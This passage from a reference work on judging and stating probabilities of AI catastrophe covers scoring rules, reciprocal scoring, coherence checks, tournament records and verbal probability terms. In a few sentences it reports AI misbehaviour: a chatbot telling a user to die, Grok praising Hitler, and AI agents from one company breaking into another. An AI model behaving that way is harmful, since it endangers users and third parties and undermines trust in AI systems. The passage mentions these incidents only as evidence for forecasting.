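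| Penalty | Ana (10%) | Ben (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if the dam holds | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, if the dam fails | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic, if the dam holds | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic, if the dam fails | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The two rules treat very small probabilities differently. If Ben had said one in a million and the dam had failed, his Brier penalty would have risen only from 0.98 to 1.00, but his logarithmic penalty would have tripled to 13.8. If he had said 0%, his logarithmic penalty would have been infinite, and no number of accurate forecasts afterward could have offset it.

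Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If Ana believes 10% and says so, her expected Brier penalty is 0.09. If she says 0% or 20% instead, it is 0.10. A rule that used the absolute difference between p and y as the penalty would reward dishonesty, because her expected penalty would be 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%.

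### One outcome

If the dam holds, Ben gets the better score, but this is very weak evidence that he was right. He gave that outcome 99% and Ana gave it 90%, so it favours him by only 1.1 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally should now give Ben a 52% chance of having the better number. About 32 similar dams would all have to hold to favour him by 20 to 1. A single failure would favour Ana by 10 to 1, which is much stronger evidence but still not proof.

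*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people, most of them AI researchers, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, but that does not refute the forecast, which gave this outcome a 90% chance. The number of respondents does not make the forecast easier to test, since they were all forecasting the same event. If 2075 passes without such a machine, that will be much stronger evidence against the forecast, because the outcome would be five times as likely if the chance by that date had been 50% rather than 90%.

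Forecasts of extinction are harder to judge because they can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade runs until September 2036. If people are alive then, everyone who gave a lower number will score better than he does, but if they aren't, nobody will calculate any scores. So in every future with scores, the best possible forecast was 0%. A forecaster who cared only about her score should say 0% whatever she believed, which means the scoring rules are no longer proper. Forecasts of a catastrophe that leaves survivors avoid this problem, although most people who make a forecast for 2100 will not live to see it scored.

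### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is not a good reason to trust their forecasts of very rare events, because a forecaster can do well on ordinary questions and still enormously exaggerate small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that an examiner would need on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G. They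 conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

With a floor of ε = 0.01, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly there. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about ε²/4 by the logarithmic score, or 0.000025 per question, and ε³/3 by the Brier score, or 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores far more, including luck in which questions a forecaster gets. Someone who correctly says 50% will on average score worse than someone with easier questions who correctly says 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaging over N questions divides this noise by the square root of N, so N has to be enormous before the noise is smaller than F's advantage.

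Most of that noise comes from giving F and G different questions. The recalculation that follows is this reference's own, not theirs. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99% of questions where their forecasts agree, and the luck cancels. What remains is the difference between their scores on the other 1%. Its standard deviation, again averaged over all questions, is about ε/2 for the logarithmic score, or 0.005 instead of 0.32. For a 95% chance of ranking F first, the examiner needs

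N = (1.645 × standard deviation of the difference / F's average advantage)²

which is (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)², or about 108,000. For the Brier score the standard deviation is ε²/√3 and the answer is about 81,000.

| Questions | Needed with the logarithmic score | Needed with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
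| The same questions for both | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The last row leaves out the questions on which F and G agree. About five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, and F would usually score better than G. Asking a thousand questions about rare events is a lot of work, but a large tournament could do it. These figures are only rough estimates, because they assume that the events are independent and that F knows the probabilities, which no human forecaster does. Still, they show that the exaggeration can be detected in principle.

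The test is shorter still for a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Suppose 300 such events all fail to happen. That result was almost certain if each had a one-in-a-million chance, but if each had a 1% chance, its probability was 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The result is therefore about 20 times as likely under the one-in-a-million forecast. If exactly one of the 300 had happened, that result would be about 500 times as likely under the 1% forecast.

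So the number of questions is a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It is harder to find 300 events comparable to extinction by AI. An examiner could count 300 releases of AI models that did not cause extinction, but even the most worried forecasters never gave each release a 1% chance of causing it. She could instead use other rare events, such as dam failures and coups, to learn whether someone handles small probabilities sensibly in general. That would expose a habit of saying 1% about everything unlikely, but it would not show whether this person is right to say 1% about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

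A forecast can be judged even when it gives an event a very low probability. Goodwin and Wright note that a given set of numbers in the British national lottery then had one chance in 13,983,816 of winning, and that this forecast was perfectly calibrated although hardly any single set ever won. People know the probability because they know how the draw works. Forecasts of rogue AI would need a track record in place of that knowledge.

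Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upward, but they overstate the effect. They argue that because a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong suffers the infinite logarithmic penalty, someone with only a vague range in mind should rationally report its higher end. Suppose she considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% equally plausible as the true risk. She gets the best expected score under both rules by reporting the mean, about 1%, which is also the number she needs for making decisions. The mean is ten times her median, a gap their own footnote implies is possible, but it still represents her uncertainty honestly.

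### Predicting one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed building tournaments around reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters are scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The organisers randomly divide people with excellent forecasting records into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Both teams can be scored as soon as they have answered, even if the question is about an engineered pandemic 25 years away.

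This resembles a newspaper beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose. Such a game can go wrong if everyone settles on an arbitrary answer, such as 50%, so the proposal depends on rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. If a team cannot communicate with the other team and knows only that the other team's members are careful and well informed, it should guess that they will give the answer the evidence supports.

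There is some evidence that this method works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions with checkable outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is a good result for questions where people had evidence to learn from. According to the 2022 proposal, the method may also hold up better than ordinary scoring over long horizons, because people who get quick feedback should take more care, but the proposal's curves for this are projections, not data.

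The main weakness, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two teams that share a misconception will predict each other very well. The method also gives a lone forecaster who has noticed something important no reason to say so, unless she expects the other team to notice it too. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method depends on effort bringing people closer to the true answer, which they doubt for AI because there is so little evidence to study. And because the XPT's medians are public, a participant in a new tournament can skip that effort by starting from 0.38% and adjusting a little. Skill at predicting the other team is therefore ambiguous evidence of accuracy, as it was in the XPT, where the best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

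### Checking forecasts against themselves

A coherence check asks whether someone's probabilities fit together. It needs no outcome at all. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use it to test how people add up risk over time. If an event has the same independent chance f every year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

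1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance over a century is 63.4%. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Research on judgement has repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates. One explanation in the paper is that people do not really think in probabilities, but decide that a regime is aggressive, turn that impression into a number for the first period, and hardly change it when the period gets longer.

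The same check works on forecasts about AI. A constant 10% chance of extinction per decade would come to about 54% between now and 2100. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade and also 10% by 2100 can be consistent only if she believes that nearly all of the danger will be over in ten years. Asking for both numbers reveals that belief. A failed check can also reveal careless answers, as it did when a narrower version of AI Impacts' question drew a higher median than the general one.

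Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A forecaster can be consistent and wildly wrong, so the check can rule out some forecasts but can't show whether a consistent 0.1% or a consistent 20% is more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that two errors can cancel. Someone who starts with too high an estimate and then fails to raise it for longer periods may end up close to the truth.

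### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Philip Tetlock's study is also one of the few that graded long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts could be graded in 2022. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

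This counts against the view that nobody can see 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that gave forecasters "a sporting chance". They used slow-moving conditions that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and left out those with a rate of change close to zero. They also acknowledge small samples, weak measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. AI is a fast-moving subject, and an event that has never happened lies outside the range they tested.

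In one robustness check, they rescored the forecasts as if history had gone slightly differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The ranking of forecasters over a quarter of a century therefore depended on a single rare event that did not happen. A ranking of AI forecasters could likewise depend on one event, and until it happens or the danger passes, the people who expected it will look like the worse forecasters.

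### Early warnings

Another approach is to find nearer events that would change people's minds about the distant one. Karger and colleagues suggest arranging them in a conditional tree. Their example asks whether AI systems will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and finally whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The four branches end in made-up probabilities of catastrophe ranging from 1% to 20%, and observers would learn from the 2030 and 2045 results which branch they were on. A tree that started with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would be useless, because the result wouldn't change the probability of catastrophe.

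They measure the value of a question with an evidence ratio. This is the gap between the average forecast if an early event happens and the average if it doesn't, divided by the average spread among forecasters within each case, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. If forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average when the early event happens and 4% when it doesn't, and their answers typically vary by 4 percentage points in both cases, the ratio is about 2. A high ratio means that the average forecast depends heavily on whether the event happens, compared with how much forecasters disagree within each case.

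A forecaster's current estimate must also equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% today, thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise her estimate to 15% if it did. She must then lower it to 2.5% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. If she would raise her estimate when the sign appears but never lower it when it doesn't, she isn't treating the sign as evidence.

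Good warning signs are hard to find. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of the chance of a global nuclear war, but it is very unlikely. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change those estimates. Useful warning signs lie somewhere between the two. Finding them is even harder for AI, because the most and least worried XPT participants largely agreed about the shorter-term questions, so the outcomes will do little to show which group is right.

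The weak point of every tree is the link between its last checkable event and the catastrophe. Forecasters can learn whether the programming score passed 70%, but how much this raises the risk remains a judgement. The method does, however, commit forecasters in advance to how they will revise their estimates. If AI researchers had written down in 2022 how far they would revise theirs after a company's agents broke into another company, readers could have checked after July 2026 whether they did. Without that record, believers and sceptics could each fit the attack into what they already thought.

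Karger and colleagues would also reward explanations that improve readers' forecasts. If a reader raises her forecast from 40% to 60% after seeing an argument and the event then happens, her Brier penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the argument's score is the difference, 0.20. This distinguishes arguments that make readers more accurate from those that merely persuade them. The method also needs an outcome, so it can test arguments about next year's AI systems but not about the end of humanity.

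### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts made in 2022. Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on demanding tests. MATH and the International Mathematical Olympiad consist of competition mathematics, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

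| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the result favoured the experts by a factor of between two and four. These results are not independent, because faster general progress would raise all four scores together. Their combined weight is therefore probably closer to that of one or two independent results than to the 65 to 1 or so in the experts' favour that four would give.

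The experts may also have been more accurate about AI because they expect rapid change in general, rather than because they have special insight into AI. On climate technology, the same tendency made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

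Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple programs, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, because individual errors partly cancelled. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating the speed of AI progress.

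The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

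After the XPT, the institute wrote in a 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

#### Forecasters who expected a lot

The best-known forecast on the other side predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

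*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario on each measurable prediction, and put the overall pace at about 65%. At that rate, something the scenario expected after 12 months takes about 18. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, and the company reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion about four months late.

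The grades for other items depend heavily on the grader's choices. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times the pace in the graph originally published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75% rather than 65%, because nearly half of them are about computing power and most of those were on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue for the lower figure even though it makes their own forecast look worse, which is evidence that they grade honestly. They moved the scenario's takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

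Kokotajlo's earlier forecast did better. In 2021 he described what AI would look like up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises how much of it came true. The misses it lists include American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came earlier than he expected. AI-generated propaganda also did not increase as he predicted. This is an impressive record for one person, but the blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*. People also remember Kokotajlo's 2021 post because it turned out well, and anyone who judges forecasters by their most famous success will overrate them.

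Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a fairer picture because it grades a larger group, the 421 people who made forecasts for that year in a public survey. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better and cheaper than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and half of the group expected such machines by 2030.

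| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts set the level at 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
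| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The alarmed forecasters were close on most of the tests and did not systematically exaggerate. They expected too much of AI on one test and too little on two others. They underestimated revenue by almost half, but overestimated how worried the public would be. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of results did not show which group was more accurate.

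Some bold predictions failed. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of mostly false to Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. It also records a 60% forecast that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. None did, but a single failed forecast at 60% is weak evidence against the forecaster.

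Sceptics have stated fewer of their expectations in a form that can be graded. One exception is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The second prediction is reasonably clear, but the first is already hard to grade because readers will disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as particularly scary. Open Philanthropy had the same problem when it studied historical long-range forecasts, many of which were too imprecise to grade or depended on information that nobody could later obtain.

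### From capability to catastrophe

This record is mostly about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting capability milestones is worthwhile and that someone who has done it well will probably do so again. It is much less clear that the skill carries over to forecasting catastrophes, which also depend on what goals the systems end up with, whether people notice a problem and how governments react. Someone can be excellent at extending a benchmark's trend without knowing much about any of these.

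One forecaster might think that highly capable AI has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, while another thinks it has a 40% chance. If both correctly predicted every AI test result of the next five years, their scores on all the resolved questions would be identical.

A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* pointed out that its claims about test scores and revenue can be checked, but nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* made few checkable predictions about misbehaviour. One was that real use would produce no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The grading lists the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. It is only a possible one because the prediction excluded behaviour that users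 had deliberately prompted, and the episode included both prompted and unprompted behaviour.

The 2025 survey addressed danger more directly by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The forecasters gave a 65% chance that the rating for AI acting autonomously would rise from low to medium and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Both ratings rose. But they record what the company concluded about its models' abilities, not how much harm anyone suffered. The company can also change them. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April, so nobody could grade the forecast for it.

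Errors about capability should still have some effect on estimates of catastrophe. A superforecaster might have reached 0.4% by giving highly capable AI a 20% chance of arriving in time and catastrophe a 2% chance if it did. If she raises the first number to 80% because of the results on mathematics and language, her total becomes 1.6%, which is four times as high but still far below 10%. To reach 10%, she would also have to raise the second number, and the test scores provide little evidence about that. The attack on Hugging Face is more direct evidence, but none of the graded forecasts included a probability for anything like it.

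## How should a claim about such a probability be stated?

A forecaster can say exactly what she means even if nobody can check her forecast for decades. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to make clear what they expect to happen, when, and how likely it is. They must also state the assumptions on which a judgement depends and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. A claim about AI should include much the same information.

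### What a complete claim contains

If a town official announces a 10% chance of a flood without defining "flood", some residents will picture wet streets and others water up to their roofs. Similarly, someone who hears a probability for "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" and remembers only "extinction" will overestimate the chance that everyone dies.

The announcement also needs to state a time period. If the official means 10% a year, the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 96%, assuming the risk stays the same. If he means 10% over the whole 30 years, the yearly chance is only about 0.35%. A warning without a time period can't turn out wrong, since the flood may always come later.

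The conditions include the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. The official's 10% may depend on the town's pumps working. A resident who doesn't know this might conclude that the town doesn't need the pumps, although the chance without them could be 40%. Similarly, a low probability of an AI catastrophe may depend on heavy spending on safety, in which case it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason to cut that spending. The opposite mistake is to treat the probability without precautions as a prediction of what will happen.

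When one event depends on another, it helps to give separate probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, recommend this to scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They point out that people can be fairly sure of an effect while very unsure of its cause. For example, a researcher may doubt that anyone will build superintelligence by 2036 but feel confident about what would follow if someone did.

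If the official says only that there is "some chance" of a flood, each resident will guess a number. A minimum such as "at least 10%" is better, but it leaves out how much higher the chance might be.

When people aren't told the evidence behind a number, they tend to judge it by the speaker's reputation. The official's number may be based on 80 years of river measurements or only on a feeling of unease. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for a "traceable account", which describes the evidence, how good and consistent it is, and how much experts agree about it. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. If five colleagues at one AI company all say 10%, their agreement is stronger evidence if they arrived at the number separately.

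Finally, the claim should include what would change the estimate. If the official explains in advance that heavy rain upstream would raise the chance to 30%, people are less likely to think he made a mistake when he raises it. ODNI also requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from their earlier ones. Joseph Carlsmith does not seem to have explained the change when he raised his estimate to more than 10%, so readers can't tell which of his beliefs changed.

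### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the warning, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but one had meant a chance of about 20% and another about 80%.

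*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with worse consequences. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put the chance of success at roughly 30% but told him the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote their report said they expected people to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better, and the invasion failed.

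Kent proposed a short list of terms, each tied to a range of odds. He wanted to keep "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned phrases such as "distinct possibility". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote. A later survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, published by the CIA, partly supports both sides, since respondents agreed reasonably well on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on what "possible" meant.

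Official lists of probability terms have not settled the matter, because organisations define the same words differently. The table shows which term each list assigns to several probabilities. The first two probabilities are the median estimates that superforecasters and AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for extinction by AI by 2100.

| Probability | Kent's list | US intelligence standard | Climate panel |
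|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | No term | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 8% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 38% | Probably not | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 58% | Chances about even | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Likely |

The climate panel's categories also overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The US standard divides the scale into seven separate bands, but the lowest begins at 1%, so it has no term for the superforecasters' estimate or any of the much smaller ones.

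Publishing a list of official meanings for probability words does not make readers use them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When the sentences contained only words, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. When the official numbers followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%, still short of full agreement. Giving readers a link to the full list, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, helped much less. Most participants were Australian volunteers, so officials who read such reports every day might do better.

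Readers are especially likely to misread probability words when the event is terrible. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted meant a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also cites studies of the climate panel's terms, which found that readers overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Someone who reads that extinction is "very unlikely" may therefore imagine a larger risk than the writer meant.

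The phrase used for a probability can also imply whether to act on a risk. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that some phrases draw attention to the chance that an event will happen, and others to the chance that it won't. "It is possible that AI will kill everyone" and "it is doubtful that AI will kill everyone" could both describe a 5% chance, but the first sounds like a reason to act and the second like a reason not to worry. Numbers have this problem to a lesser degree, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving.

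### Do the digits carry information?

If forecasters can't tell 2% from 4%, replacing both with "almost no chance" loses no accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in tournaments on world politics between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each of more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people with the midpoint of its band (under the US standard, 2% and 4% both become 3%) and recalculated the Brier penalties. The penalties rose, and Mellers and colleagues report by how much.

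| Forecasters | Seven US bands, average rise | Seven US bands, median rise | Seven equal bands, average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 1.7% | 10.4% |

Rounding hardly reduced the accuracy of ordinary forecasters, but it noticeably reduced that of the best ones. Among superforecasters, the average rise in error is much larger than the median, so some of them must have lost far more accuracy than others. Equal bands reduced accuracy more than the US bands did, probably because they group everything from 0% to 14% together, while the US bands are narrower near 0% and 100%.

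Friedman told the Early Warning Project, a group that estimates the risk of mass atrocities, that precision generally helped most with very small probabilities and that forecasters could reliably distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance (*When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*). This matters for AI because much of the dispute is about small numbers. Rounding to the US bands would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 3%, the same as the AI experts' figure, and hide the disagreement between the two groups.

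But the tournament questions were about events such as whether Syria's president would lose power by the end of 2016. The forecasters soon learned the answers, and those who had practised longer tended to make finer distinctions. Nobody has shown that anyone can distinguish a 2% chance of extinction from a 5% chance.

The main objection to numbers is that a figure such as 3.7% looks like a measurement, and readers may assume that a method lies behind it. The US National Intelligence Council once declined to put precise numbers on its judgements because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raise a similar concern about models that calculate the risk from many separate estimates. Based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, they warn that more detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor.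 Five uncertain inputs form ten pairs that might depend on each other, and ten inputs form 45, but most current models assume that all the inputs are independent. A slight change to one poorly supported assumption can also change their results a lot.

The objection to decimals is sound, but it does not justify going back to words. "Unlikely" tells the reader less than "about 10%, and this is a guess", even when both express the same guess. Forecasters can avoid false precision by rounding the number and saying where it came from. For small risks, it makes sense to keep the order of magnitude when rounding, so 0.38% can become 0.4% but not 0%. Forecasters should also give the odds next to the percentage, for example "3%, or about 1 in 33", because the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment suggested that the format and accompanying examples can greatly change people's answers.

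### How firm is the number?

Two estimates can give the same probability but rest on very different evidence. Heads has a 50% probability for a coin known to be fair and for one bent in an unknown way, but only the second estimate should change after a few tosses. Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who both worked on the rounding study, distinguish how likely an event is from how much confidence the estimate deserves. People often confuse the two. A forecaster may have only weak evidence for a low probability of extinction, and can have good reasons for a probability near 50%.

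ODNI tells analysts never to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes "we have low confidence that extinction is very unlikely", some readers will conclude that extinction is fairly likely. A clearer version is "Extinction by 2100 is very unlikely (5–20%). Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it rests on a few disputed arguments." Leaving out the explanation can do harm. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviewers to check whether analysts express their uncertainty properly.

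The climate panel has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its authors judge confidence by the quality and amount of evidence (limited, medium or robust) and by how far experts agree (low, medium or high), then combine these into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that these levels are not probabilities, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance that a finding is true. *Confident, likely, or both* cites criticism that the panel's authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

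Under the panel's rules, authors would probably not give a number for the likelihood of extinction by AI. They may state a likelihood on its own only when their confidence in it is high or very high. When they know little about the processes that determine an outcome, or can't measure them, they should describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on, without giving even a confidence level. For rogue AI, the description would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement". This is honest, but a government could not tell from it whether the danger was closer to one in ten or one in ten million. The guidance also encourages authors to give numbers for unlikely but very damaging outcomes when possible. For an individual forecaster, a rough number with a clear statement of low confidence seems more useful than no number.

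A range can show how firm an estimate is, but only if the forecaster explains what it covers. "Between 0.1% and 20%" might be the lowest and highest answers in a survey, or the results of one person's calculation under different assumptions, as when Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises. It might also mean that the forecaster is 90% sure her estimate would fall in that range if she learned much more about the subject. Readers who mistake a survey's range for one person's uncertainty may think everyone is undecided when most respondents are quite sure of opposite answers.

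A distribution also shows how much weight a forecaster gives each value. The forecaster might think, for example, that the risk depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

| How hard alignment is | Chance that this is the case | Risk of catastrophe if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 0.1% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 1% |
| Very hard | 20% | 30% |

Her probability of catastrophe is the mean, 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6.4%, while the median is 1%. As with Alex Bates's simulations, most of the mean comes from a minority of cases, so neither figure is enough to describe her view. A good summary would be "about 6%, nearly all of it from a one-in-five chance that alignment is very hard". This also shows what would change her estimate. Proof that alignment is very hard would raise it to 30%, and proof that it isn't would lower it to about 0.55%.

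### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Some critics think that forecasters overstate what they know even when they give a distribution. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that forecasters usually have no good reason to choose one shape of distribution over another. He wants experts to report separately how much evidence they have for a catastrophe, how much against it, and how much they don't know.

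Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three you can see, one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so you can be 1/6 (17%) confident of rolling one. He calls this *belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Two faces are blank, so up to four could have a star. The *plausibility* of a star, meaning whatever the evidence does not rule out, is therefore 4/6 (67%). If you assume that the hidden faces have the same share of stars as the visible ones, the *probability* of a star is 1/3 (33%).

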